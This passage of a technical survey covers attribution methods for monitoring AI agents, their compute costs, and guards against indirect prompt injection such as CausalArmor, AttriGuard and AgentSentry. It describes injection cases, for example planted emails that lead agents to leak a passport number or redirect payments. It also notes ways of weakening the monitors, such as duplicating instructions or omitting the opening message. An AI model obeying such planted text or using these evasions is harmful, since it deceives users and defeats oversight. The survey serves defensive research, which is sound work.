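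Huang and Chan applied the correction to eight attribution methods and to random scores, using one Llama model, one Mistral model and five datasets. When they kept the high-scoring words, every method beat random scores on average, but none was clearly the best. When they removed those words, their own method had the highest average on both models, but random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other.

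Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the information. This is a problem for a monitor, which usually acts on the few highest scores. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task. The correction also doesn't solve the earlier problem, since embeddings set to zero are still unfamiliar inputs.

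### Models trained to handle the test

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include that problem in their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions.

- **Agreement.** The scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a chosen tolerance. If $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the predicted change in the output's logit and $\Delta\ell$ is the measured one, then $|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$.
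- **Validity.** The intervention is of a kind that the model's training prepared it to handle.

A leave-one-out score meets the first condition for the removal it measures, because the score is the effect of that removal. It can still fail to predict the effect of removing two elements together when they repeat each other. In an ordinary model it also fails the second condition, because training doesn't specify how the model should respond to a missing passage. DeltaTrace probably has the same problem, since its second run replaces the whole source with end-of-sequence tokens.

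Most attribution methods explain an existing model that was trained only to predict text. Madsen and colleagues instead built Steerling-8B to meet both conditions. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. Training masks a varying share of the text, so the model learns to treat the mask as an absence of information. During instruction training, the researchers kept masking the user's messages as well as the answers so that the model would remain familiar with partly masked prompts.

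The second change is a layer of concepts just before the output. The training data carried labels for more than 33,000 concepts, such as particular topics or tones, and the model learned a vector for each. It also learned a larger set of unlabelled concepts. Each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions of all these concepts and a residual they don't explain, so it is possible to calculate in advance how much removing a concept's term from the sum will change the logit. In an ordinary model, by contrast, a probe can find a concept that the network never uses.

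After the main training and a shorter second stage, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the size of the logit contributions, and the residual accounted for the rest. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so people can't necessarily interpret 87.6% of a prediction.

A steering experiment by Madsen and colleagues shows why validity matters, because having the concepts in the network was not enough for interventions on earlier layers to work well. They added a concept's vector to earlier layers and had another model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality. At the end of the main training, the concept's presence scored 1.07 and quality scored 0.97, compared with a quality score of 1.11 without steering. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the steering was. They attribute both failures to the absence of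 such additions in training. In a controlled comparison, adding short phases of steering practice raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 and the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24.

There is less evidence for the input scores, which a context monitor would use. The paper computes them with integrated gradients, along a path from the mask's embedding to the real token's. Training covers both ends of that path but not the blends of the two embeddings in between. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics compares input scores with the measured effect of masking a token.

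This approach also requires control over training. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks. Open models of similar size averaged between 48 and 67, but were trained with two to 16 times as much compute. An operator could instead fine-tune an existing model on inputs with missing parts. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests whether the model would be faithful if it understood such inputs, while an auditor wants to know about the model in use.

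### Comparing SHAP scores with interventions

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested agreement on a model's internal features. They used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to score each feature's influence on the classifier.

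Each intervention increased the activity of one of 116 features inside GPT-2, and its effect was the change in the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The table gives rank correlations between the attribution scores and these effects.

| Classifier | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | The classifier's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
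| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP agreed modestly with the size of the effects, but its correlations with their direction were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second result is less damning than it looks. For a linear classifier, the averaged SHAP score of feature $j$ is

$$w_j(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

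where $w_j$ is the classifier's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activity in the test sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average in a background sample. Both samples came from the same dataset, so the difference between the averages is mostly noise, and its sign is close to random. The intervention always increased the feature, so the sign of the weight was a better guide.

A monitor scores one output at a time, so the results for single sentences are more relevant to it. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features one by one, SHAP's average correlation with the size of the effect was 0.20 for the linear classifier and 0.08 for the neural network. Its average correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 and 0.09, respectively. These correlations are weak, but the scores explain the classifier, while the interventions act on GPT-2. If the two use different features,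 even a perfect explanation of the classifier would correlate poorly with the effects on GPT-2. The study also covers only one layer of a small, old model.

For the neural network, scores from SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than they did with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right. In other tests, the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

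Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited, so they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the affected features with an AUROC of 79%. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was only 52%. If this holds more widely, attribution should be better at detecting a planted instruction than at detecting that the operator's instructions have lost their influence.

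### Stability when the output stays the same

A simpler check is to reword or reorder the context in ways that leave the output unchanged and see whether the scores stay the same. Sengupta and colleagues applied this check to RISE.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) applies the check to a monitor that traces unsafe replies in long conversations to earlier user turns. The researchers reworded every user turn and left the assistant's turns unchanged. In conversations where no turn was responsible, the rate of false attributions barely changed, from 26.6% to 27.0%. But rewording greatly changed how the monitor ranked the turns, with an average rank correlation of only 0.419 between the scores before and after.

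Attribution scores can be stable without being faithful to the model. A score based only on a passage's length would stay the same under any reordering, regardless of how the model used the passage. An unstable score may also be correct, because rewording the input can lead the model to rely on a different passage for the same answer. To tell these cases apart, a tester can remove the same elements from both versions of the input and check whether their measured effects changed along with the scores.

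People can also deliberately distort explanations while barely changing the model's prediction, so tests on ordinary inputs don't guarantee that the scores will stay faithful under attack.

### The debate over attention

Researchers first debated many of these issues in the case of attention. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights in text classifiers could lead to nearly the same prediction. They concluded that a particular set of weights often does not meaningfully explain the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed this. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only possible one.

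The reply is sound, since finding a second set of weights that would give the same answer doesn't show that the first set played no part in producing it. But it leaves open whether the actual weights predict the effect of an intervention. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), the question is still contested, and most of the early studies used classifiers, which don't generate text. The researchers argue for testing generative models directly by shifting the attention and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

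How well attention scores describe a generative model depends on the model and the task. When Basu and Chakraborty tested attention by deletion on four English datasets, its win rates ranged from 44% for GPT-2 to 95% for Qwen 2.5, both on the same film reviews. In Huang and Chan's removal test, attention from the last layer averaged slightly below random scores on one model and slightly above them on the other. AT2 does not require a general answer, because it weights each attention head by how much that head helps predict the measured effects of removing text.

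## What attribution costs per context element

The compute needed for an attribution score depends mainly on how much text a model has to reprocess. Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the model per context element for each action or answer a monitor checks.

### Counting tokens

Suppose an agent's context contains 20 tool results of 1,000 tokens each, followed by a 500-token user request, and the agent proposes a 200-token action. The whole sequence is 20,700 tokens long. The model already computed the action's log-probability while writing it, so the monitor only needs to recompute it with each tool result removed in turn. This takes 20 runs of 19,700 tokens each, or 394,000 tokens in total, about 19 times the length of the original sequence.

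With $n$ elements of $T$ tokens each, a request of $q$ tokens and an output of $m$ tokens, the full length is $N = nT + q + m$. Leave-one-out processes $n(N - T)$ tokens. Liu and colleagues convert token counts to operation counts using the common approximation that a model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ operations per token.

The table applies the same count to other methods. It counts a backward pass as one run because attribution needs gradients for the network's activations but not its weights.

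| Method | Tokens processed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n(N-T)$ | 394,000 |
| Each element alone | $n(T+q+m)$ | 34,000 |
| ContextCite, $s = 32$ subsets of half the context | $s(nT/2+q+m)$ | 342,400 |
| AttnTrace, $s = 30$ subsets of 40% of the context | $s(0.4nT+q+m)$ | 261,000 |
| Shapley values, $k = 10$ random orders | $k(n-1)(nT/2+q+m)$ | 2.03 million |
| Gradient saliency | $2N$ | 41,400 |
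| Integrated gradients, $k = 50$ steps | $2kN$ | 2.07 million |
| Attention recorded during generation | 0 | 0 |

The ranking changes with the size of the elements. If the operator splits the same 20,000 tokens into 200 elements of 100 tokens, leave-one-out processes 4.12 million tokens, while ContextCite with 32 subsets and both gradient methods need the same compute as before. Sampling subsets is therefore a poor choice for 20 tool results but a good one for 200 sentences, if only a few of the sentences matter.

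Using attention weights requires no extra runs, but storing them can take a lot of memory. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces about 4.2 billion weights for the 200 output tokens, which would fill 8.5 GB at two bytes each. A monitor can instead add up each head's attention to each tool result as the model writes, which leaves 20 numbers per head. The fastest implementations of attention discard the weights as they go, so the operator may have to modify the software or recompute the weights.

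The number of targets also affects the comparison. If an answer has ten sentences, a single run without passage A gives the log-probability of all ten, so leave-one-out can score every sentence without extra runs. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each sentence. An agent's successive tool calls take more computation to check because the context grows between them, and the monitor has to start again for each call. Checking thirty privileged actions at this context length with plain leave-one-out would require processing nearly 12 million tokens.

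### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

AttriBoT (Liu et al., 2024) reduces the computation that leave-one-out requires by reusing stored activations, scoring elements in groups and using proxy models.

*Stored activations.* The network computes each token's key and value vectors from that token and the ones before it. Removing the tenth tool result therefore leaves the vectors for the first nine unchanged, and the monitor can reuse the copies that the model stored during generation. It only has to process what comes after the gap. Removing the first tool result still takes 19,700 tokens, but removing the last takes 700. The total is

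$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}T + n(q+m) = 190{,}000 + 14{,}000 = 204{,}000.$$

Apart from rounding errors, the scores are identical to those from full runs. In theory this technique doubles the speed when the context is much longer than the request and output, but Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

The saving depends on the order of the context. In many agents, the user's request comes before the tool results, so removing the request requires running the model on the other 20,200 tokens. A monitor that compares the request with the tool results cannot skip that run.

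The monitor can divide the 20 tool results into four groups of five, remove each group as a unit, and then remove the members of the highest-scoring group one at a time. This takes 4 + 5 = 9 runs instead of 20. For $n$ elements in groups of $H$, the method takes $n/H + H$ runs, which is smallest when $H$ is close to the square root of $n$. For 400 elements, groups of 20 would reduce 400 runs to 40.

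Liu and colleagues also discard the low-scoring groups before the second stage, so each of the last five runs processes 4,700 tokens instead of 19,700. This requires one more run, on the shortened context, to compute a new starting log-probability.

| Procedure | Runs | Tokens | Tokens with stored activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each element | 20 | 394,000 | 204,000 |
| Groups, then members, in the full context | 9 | 161,300 | 46,300 to 121,300 |
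| Groups, then members, in the shortened context | 10 | 92,000 | 52,000 |

The range in the second row depends on whether the top group comes last or first.

Grouping can miss things that individual scoring would catch. If two planted texts in different groups work only when both are present, the shortened context contains just one of them, and the second stage may find nothing. Copies in different groups are a problem for both procedures, so Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before scoring. For questions that depend on a small part of the context, they suggest keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences.

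Running the removals on a smaller proxy model reduces the arithmetic per token in proportion to the model's size. An 8-billion-parameter proxy for a 70-billion-parameter model reduces it by a factor of 8.75. The proxy can't use the large model's stored activations, so it first has to process the full context itself, which brings the total to 224,700 tokens. This takes about as much arithmetic as processing 25,700 tokens on the large model, so scoring all 20 tool results requires little more arithmetic than running the large model over the context once more.

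The proxy can also filter the elements so that the large model scores only those the proxy ranks highest. The 8-billion-parameter proxy's top ten elements included 85% of those that the large model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored unusually high.

### How much accuracy AttriBoT loses

Liu and colleagues tested these techniques on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They computed exact leave-one-out scores with the large model, identified the elements with unusually high scores, and measured how close to the top each faster method ranked them. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from the 8-billion-parameter proxy correlated with the large model's at 0.94, and those from a 1-billion-parameter proxy at 0.88. For almost any amount of computing time, some combination of the techniques ranked the high-scoring elements better than ContextCite, attention, gradients or text similarity.

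The fastest combinations were more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and could score the context 30 times faster than the large model wrote its response. Liu and colleagues compared the rankings with evidence that people had marked in HotpotQA, and found that average precision fell by only 10% at a 300-fold speed-up. The rankings agreed less well with the large model's own scores. A monitor needs agreement with those scores, because a sentence that supports an answer may not have influenced it.

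Liu and colleagues also tried proxies from unrelated families, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B. The techniques still worked but were somewhat less accurate. All the contexts were short, averaging between 1,249 and 4,116 tokens, so the tests don't show how much accuracy the shortcuts lose on an agent's full history.

### Why long contexts cost more than the token count suggests

Each token attends to every token before it, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the context's length. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional vectors, attention takes about a third as much computation as everything else at 20,700 tokens, and more than three times as much at 200,000 tokens.

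This reduces the benefit of stored activations. They let the monitor skip the early tokens, which have few predecessors, but it still has to process the late ones, which have many. In the example, reuse reduces the number of tokens by 48% but the number of token pairs by only 32%. Shortening the context reduces pairs more than tokens. Without reuse, scoring groups first and then working in the shortened context reduces tokens by 77% and pairs by 85%.

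### The cost of conditional attribution

RISE, the conditional attribution score, needs one estimate of conditional mutual information per element. According to Sengupta and colleagues, its total compute is the number of elements times the compute per estimate, which depends on the number of samples and the length of the vector that represents each element.

The estimator needs many samples because conditional mutual information is an average over contexts and outputs. To measure what an email adds, it needs samples in which the email differed while the rest of the context was similar. A nearest-neighbour estimator, one of three kinds that Sengupta and colleagues name, finds these by comparing samples. In a simple version, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, and the estimator repeats them for each element.

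GPT-2, the main model in the paper's tests, represents a token with 768 numbers. If each context element has a vector of that length, conditioning on 19 other elements means matching 14,592 numbers at once, and a thousand samples would contain hardly any close matches. The operator therefore has to compress each element to a few numbers, which could erase the difference between a planted instruction and harmless text on the same subject.

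According to Sengupta and colleagues, RISE uses cached representations and next-token distributions to avoid running the model again for each element. This works only if the cache contains the right comparisons. When an agent reads a new email and proposes a payment, its run shows how likely the payment is with the email present. To find out how likely the payment is without the email, the monitor can either run the model again, as leave-one-out does for each element, or estimate the likelihood from earlier prompts.

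A busy service may already have those prompts in its logs. Producing 1,000 of them from scratch at this context length would take 20.7 million tokens. But an estimate based on old prompts describes how the model usually relies on emails, while a monitor must determine whether this particular email caused this payment. Sengupta and colleagues report no running times. Their identical results suggest that their code computed leave-one-out scores in some tests, which would mean it ran the model once per element in those tests.

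They also propose a version that reduces computation by conditioning only on the most recent elements, which shortens the vectors. However, because the score no longer conditions on older passages, two identical ones can both receive full credit, which RISE was designed to prevent.

### Measured time and memory

*AttnTrace* compares the running times of ten methods with Llama-3.1-8B on 80 GB A100 GPUs. HotpotQA has 50 retrieved passages per question. NarrativeQA contexts average about 18,400 words and are split into 100-word segments, giving roughly 184 elements each.

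| Method | HotpotQA: seconds per answer | NarrativeQA: seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Asking the model which passages it used | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| AT2 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Gradients | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Each element alone | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| AttnTrace | 8.1 | 44.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 27.1 | 464.4 |
| TracLLM | 135.3 | 644.7 |
| Shapley values | 145.5 | 1,043.2 |
| ContextCite | 170.2 | 648.3 |

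These times roughly fit the formulas. Average attention takes one run over the context. AttnTrace makes 30 runs over 40% of the context each, equivalent to 12 full runs. It took 10 times as long as average attention on HotpotQA and 13 times as long on NarrativeQA. Leave-one-out took 34 times as long as average attention with 50 elements and 141 times as long with about 184. It ran without AttriBoT's shortcuts, so a well-built version would take less time.

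FlashTrace saves time when the target is long. With $M$ target tokens and vectors of length $D$, the work in each layer grows as $M \cdot N \cdot D$ for methods that explain one token at a time, but only as $N(M+D)$ for FlashTrace. For a 5,000-token target, Pan and colleagues measured under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest alternative, a speed-up of over 130 times. That test used an input of only 100 tokens and hardware with 400 GB of GPU memory. FlashTrace avoids much less repeated work on a 200-token tool call.

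The shortcut loses little accuracy. On one set of reasoning questions, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds, while tracing every reasoning token separately took 11.2 seconds and gave a deletion score about 10% better. Memory is a greater concern. FlashTrace itself uses little working memory, but it needs the attention weights from every layer, and their size grows with the square of the sequence length. At 20,700 tokens, storing them for 32 layers of 32 heads would take nearly 900 GB, so the software has to recompute them in pieces.

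DeltaTrace needs two forward runs and one reverse pass, however many elements the context has. To save memory, it recomputes activations layer by layer during the reverse pass, so the total is roughly five runs' worth of arithmetic, or about 100,000 tokens in the example. That is less arithmetic than computing individual leave-one-out scores, even with stored activations, and it gives every token a score. Liang and colleagues timed DeltaTrace and FlashTrace on 16 short examples with Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.16, or 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per example. Peak memory was 18.76 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace, including roughly 16 GB for the model's weights. DeltaTrace's extra memory grows linearly with context length, but its attention arithmetic grows with the square of that length.

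### Learned estimators that run during generation

An operator can also run the removals in advance. AT2 does this for text by learning how much each attention head helps to predict the effect of removing part of the context. vStream, introduced by Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applies the same idea to models that reason about images and computes the scores while the model is still writing.

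1. A separate vision model divides the image into regions, typically between 16 and 128, that correspond to objects, blocks of text or parts of a diagram.
2. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers hide 32 random sets of regions by blocking all attention to them, and record how much the log-probability of the model's reasoning falls.
3. They fit one weight per attention head, so that the weighted attention to the regions predicts those falls.
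4. In use, a background process collects attention as the model writes. When the model finishes a reasoning step, the process scores every region for that step while the model starts on the next.

Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU and involved 64,000 runs with regions hidden. Leave-one-out would need as many runs for 3,200 outputs with 20 elements each, so a busy service soon saves more compute than the training used.

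The results below are averages over five types of task for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

| Method | Seconds per 10 tokens | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.010 | 0.31 |
| Average attention | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| Gradients | 2.80 | 0.64 |
| AttnLRP | 2.60 | 0.71 |
| vStream | 0.024 | 0.72 |

vStream matched AttnLRP at about a hundredth of the time per token. However, random scores should have a correlation near zero, and Kang and colleagues do not explain why theirs reached 0.31. The absolute figures are therefore hard to interpret, though the differences between methods are large enough to suggest that the learned weights help.

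Like AT2, the estimator works less well on unfamiliar tasks. When Kang and colleagues trained it on one type of task and tested it on another, the correlation fell from 0.70–0.74 to 0.53–0.65. Training on a mixture of all five types restored the correlation, but an operator can't train the estimator on attacks that don't exist yet.

More worryingly for monitoring, the estimates became less accurate when the model was reasoning toward a wrong answer, starting about 20% of the way through. This may be partly because Kang and colleagues trained the estimator only on examples that the model answered correctly. They suggest using the drop in accuracy as a warning sign, but measuring it requires hiding regions and running the model again, so the monitor would lose its speed advantage. Tracking how erratically the scores move between regions from one step to the next takes less compute, and it predicted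 failure with an AUROC of 69% after 30% of the reasoning.

The study covers only image regions. A text version would need to score tool results or passages in the same way. AT2 performed poorly on planted false passages, which suggests that a text version would also need training examples of the attacks it is meant to detect.

### Which methods fit which moment

Attention sums, learned estimators and small networks that take attention as input, as in LEMON, need little enough compute for a monitor to run them after each token. A monitor using leave-one-out could keep 20 altered contexts in memory and pass each new token through all of them, but each token would take 21 model steps instead of one.

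An agent can wait a second or two just before a tool call, which is long enough to run DeltaTrace or FlashTrace on a short context, or leave-one-out on a small proxy model with stored activations and grouped tool results. The removals within each stage are independent, so an operator with spare GPUs can run them in parallel and wait only for the slowest. AttnTrace takes 8 to 44 seconds, which is too slow for routine calls, but it could be a second check on a large payment.

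ContextCite and TracLLM are practical when the monitor only audits completed answers, because a delay of minutes is then acceptable. For finding planted text, though, AttnTrace was at least as precise as both in its developers' main comparison, and one TracLLM search takes about as long as 15 AttnTrace runs.

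## Detecting tool calls driven by injected instructions

A monitor has time before a tool call runs to test several altered versions of the context, and developers have built guards that do this to stop indirect prompt injection. *AttriGuard* presents one such guard and gives a typical example of the attack. A user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages and draft a reply to each. One message, from an attacker, tells the assistant to forward the user's passport number to an outside address. The assistant has to read the message to do its job, and it may treat the attacker's sentence as an instruction and send the number.

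In this example, the attacker needs the agent to do something extra. Other attacks only change a detail of a call that the user's task already requires, such as the recipient of a payment. These attacks are harder to stop because the operator cannot simply remove the tool.

### The margin rule in CausalArmor

Before a privileged action, CausalArmor, the guard that Kim and colleagues published in February 2026, compares the leave-one-out scores of the user request and each tool result, per token of the action. It flags a tool result $S$ if

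$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau,$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_S$ and $\bar{\Delta}_U$ are the scores per token of the tool result and the user request, and $\tau$ is a margin that the operator chooses.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice. The agent looks up her account, reads an email that contains a planted instruction, and proposes a 20-token tool call to pay Mallory.

| Element removed | Fall in log-probability | Fall per token | Flagged at margin 0 | Flagged at margin 0.3 |
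|---|---|---|---|---|
| User request | 6 | 0.30 | | |
| Account lookup | 1 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| Email | 30 | 1.50 | Yes | Yes |

At margin 0, the guard flags a tool result only if it scores above 0.30, so it flags only the email. At margin 0.3, the threshold drops to zero, and the guard also flags the harmless account lookup. The guard flags every tool result if the margin is very large and none if it is very negative.

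Dividing by length matters only when the margin is not 0, because at 0 it divides both sides of the comparison by the same number. Without the division, a margin of 0.3 would set the threshold at 5.7 in this example, and the guard would not act on the account lookup.

A low score for the user request triggers the rule only if some tool result scores higher. Kim and colleagues chose this condition because an agent can also lose track of the request simply by performing poorly. In that case, no tool result stands out, so there is none to clean.

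### Cleaning the text and the reasoning

After an alarm, the guard has a second model clean the flagged tool result, and the guard blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading that result. The second model also sees the user's request and the name of the tool, which helps it separate instructions from relevant facts.

Kim and colleagues show why blanking out the reasoning is necessary. A user tells an agent to read a landlord's notice and follow it. The notice announces a rent increase, but an attacker has added a claim that the agent must make a payment to see the full document. In one run, the guard cleaned the notice but left in the agent's earlier reasoning that it needed to make the payment, and the agent later paid. When the guard also blanked out the reasoning, the agent looked for the scheduled rent payment instead. Across all tests, blanking out the reasoning reduced attack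 success from 1.75% to 0.29% with no loss of benign utility.

### Results and latency

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates agents for banking, Slack, travel and office work, which they attacked with three fixed templates. DoomArena simulates a shop's customer service, and its attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites the product catalogue as the conversation proceeds. Each pair of figures below gives the result without CausalArmor, then with it. Latency is measured on ordinary tasks and given as a multiple of the undefended agent's latency.

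| Benchmark and agent | Attack success | Benign utility | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% → 0.5% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.30 |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.2% → 0.2% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.27 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.22 |
| DoomArena, Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% → 3.7% | 73.6% → 71.0% | 1.38 |

The AgentDojo attack figures are averages over the three templates. The two stronger agents lost 6 to 7 percentage points of utility on AgentDojo, although Kim and colleagues describe utility as close to that of an undefended agent. PromptArmor, a defence that has a language model clean every tool result, stopped about as many attacks but reduced utility and speed more. With it, Gemini 3 Pro had a benign utility of 77.3% and a latency of 1.78 times the baseline.

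CausalArmor saves time only when it rarely has to clean anything. During the AgentDojo attacks, its latency rose to between 1.4 and 2.0 times the baseline, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its latency could approach that of constant cleaning if an attacker triggered cleaning at many steps.

They also tested which proxy models could do the scoring for Gemini 3 Pro, using Gemma, Qwen and Ministral models of several sizes. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. The Gemma models, which share a developer with Gemini, gave the best balance of security and speed, but the unrelated families also worked. The test measured attack success for the whole system, so it shows that a proxy can detect a planted instruction, but not that the proxy's scores match the agent's own.

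### What the risk bound assumes

Kim and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds. It depends on two assumptions about the context after cleaning.

- With the cleaned text removed, the agent prefers the action the user wants to any malicious one. The log-probabilities differ by at least $\beta$.
- Putting the cleaned text back favours the user's action over any malicious one by at least a further $\gamma$.

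An action's log-probability in the full context equals its log-probability without the cleaned text plus the leave-one-out score of that text. The gap between the user's action and a malicious one is therefore at least $\beta + \gamma$. Since no probability exceeds 1, each malicious action has a probability of at most $e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$. Adding this up over all the malicious actions and all the steps gives

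$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot M \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $M$ is the number of malicious actions available. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and $\beta + \gamma = 8$, the limit is 1.7%. With $\beta + \gamma = 3$ it is 2.5, which is no limit at all on a probability.

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. The second assumption is, in effect, that the guard has found and neutralised the planted text, which is what a user would want to know. Kim and colleagues support the assumptions with high average utility and a fall in the average score of cleaned text, but the bound requires both assumptions to hold at every step. They also set $M$ by counting malicious tools. A payment to Mallory uses the same tool as a payment to Alice, so the count should include every harmful choice of recipient and amount, which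 could make $M$ very large.

An attacker could also weaken the scores by splitting an instruction across several tool results. Kim and colleagues argue that this is difficult, because the attacker eventually has to tell the agent to act, and the sentence that does so gets a high score. Their argument does not cover an attacker who plants the complete instruction twice, which can bring both leave-one-out scores close to zero. They suggest scoring groups of tool results as a future improvement.

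### AttriGuard reruns the agent

A leave-one-out score treats a tool result as a unit, so it credits the result in the same way whether it supplied an account number or a planted command. AttriGuard tries to separate the two cases by keeping the facts in external content, removing anything that might work as a command, and checking whether the agent would still make the same call.

1. The agent proposes a tool call as usual, and the guard holds it.
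2. A second language model rewrites the tool results. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and puts instructions into the third person, so that a command to send a report becomes a neutral remark about what the text says.
3. The agent chooses its next action again, with the rewritten tool results in place of the originals. The guard keeps the agent's earlier actions the same, since two free runs could drift apart for harmless reasons.
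4. The guard compares the calls. If the rerun contains no call to the same tool, the guard blocks the original. If it contains an identical call, the original goes ahead. If only the details differ, a language model judges whether the original still fits the user's task.
5. After a block, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to concentrate on the user's request.

In theory, AttriGuard would measure the difference between the call's log-probability with the original text and with the rewritten text. This resembles a leave-one-out score, except that rewriting keeps the text but stops it from acting as an instruction. Commercial models often do not return these probabilities, so as a rough substitute AttriGuard checks whether the model still makes the call after the rewrite.

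The amount of rewriting determines how safe and how useful the agent is. These results are for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Version | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten code-like structures only | 76.5% | 12.2% |
| Also use the third person (default) | 70.6% | 0% |
| Also delete claims that one step requires another | 67.7% | 0% |
| Default, but block any call that is not identical | 64.7% | 0% |
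| Default rewriting, with the agent acting on the rewritten text | 61.8% | 0% |

The last row shows why AttriGuard uses extra compute for a separate rerun. Rewriting sometimes damages facts that the agent needs, but this matters less when the damaged text is used only as a check.

With the guard's default settings, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0% for four models and four fixed attack templates. Without a defence, the worst template succeeded in 33% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% on Llama 3.3 70B. The developers report a loss of about 3% in benign utility, but the effect ranged from a 10-point gain on Gemini to a 5-point loss on Llama. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama lost about 20 points. The guard tests each legitimate call separately, so it has more chances to block one by mistake in long tasks.

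The perfect score probably overstates how well the method generalises. The default rewriting prompt also tells the model to delete any text presented as a message from someone to the AI assistant. The two most successful templates in the test open with such a message. This rule may explain much of the improvement from 12.2% to 0%, and an attacker can avoid triggering it by omitting the opening message.

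On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, AttriGuard reduced one attack's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini only from 94% to 39%. Its developers attribute most of the remaining successes to cases where the user's own request asks for the sensitive action, which the benchmark still counts as a successful attack.

In the developers' timing test on tasks under attack, AttriGuard increased the time per task from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds on Llama. On Llama, the agent's input tokens doubled, from 22,770 to 45,419. On Gemini, they rose by only 7%, because the undefended agent had spent many tokens carrying out the attacker's task. These counts exclude the tokens that the second model used for rewriting and judging, so the totals are higher.

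### AgentSentry and a comparison of the three guards

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reruns the agent, but does so after each tool result arrives. It replays the next step with the original tool result and with a version that omits suspected instructions. It also replays both versions after replacing the user's request with a diagnostic question that asks whether the text is trying to control the agent. It raises an alarm if removing the instructions makes the proposed action disappear and the diagnostic replay confirms that they were steering the agent. AgentSentry also checks for a gradual shift over three tool results, and for an agent that carries out a planted instruction some steps after reading it. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text.

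In one test with Qwen3-Max, agents under attack finished 92% of the users' tasks when they continued after an alarm, but only 55% when the guard stopped the task at each alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

Zhang and colleagues ran all three guards on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results across the three models.

| Guard | Attack success | Ordinary tasks in which the guard intervened |
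|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | |
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 1.5–7.3% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2–5% |

Zero successes in 949 attacks per model are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.39%. AgentSentry's developers made the comparison and used different models from Kim and colleagues, but their figures for CausalArmor are far worse than its developers reported. Ahad and colleagues rebuilt CausalArmor from its published description and got a result in between. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 3.4% of the time, but CausalArmor also cleaned text before 18 of 26 harmless privileged actions. Both independent tests suggest that CausalArmor intervenes in ordinary work much more often than selective cleaning implies.

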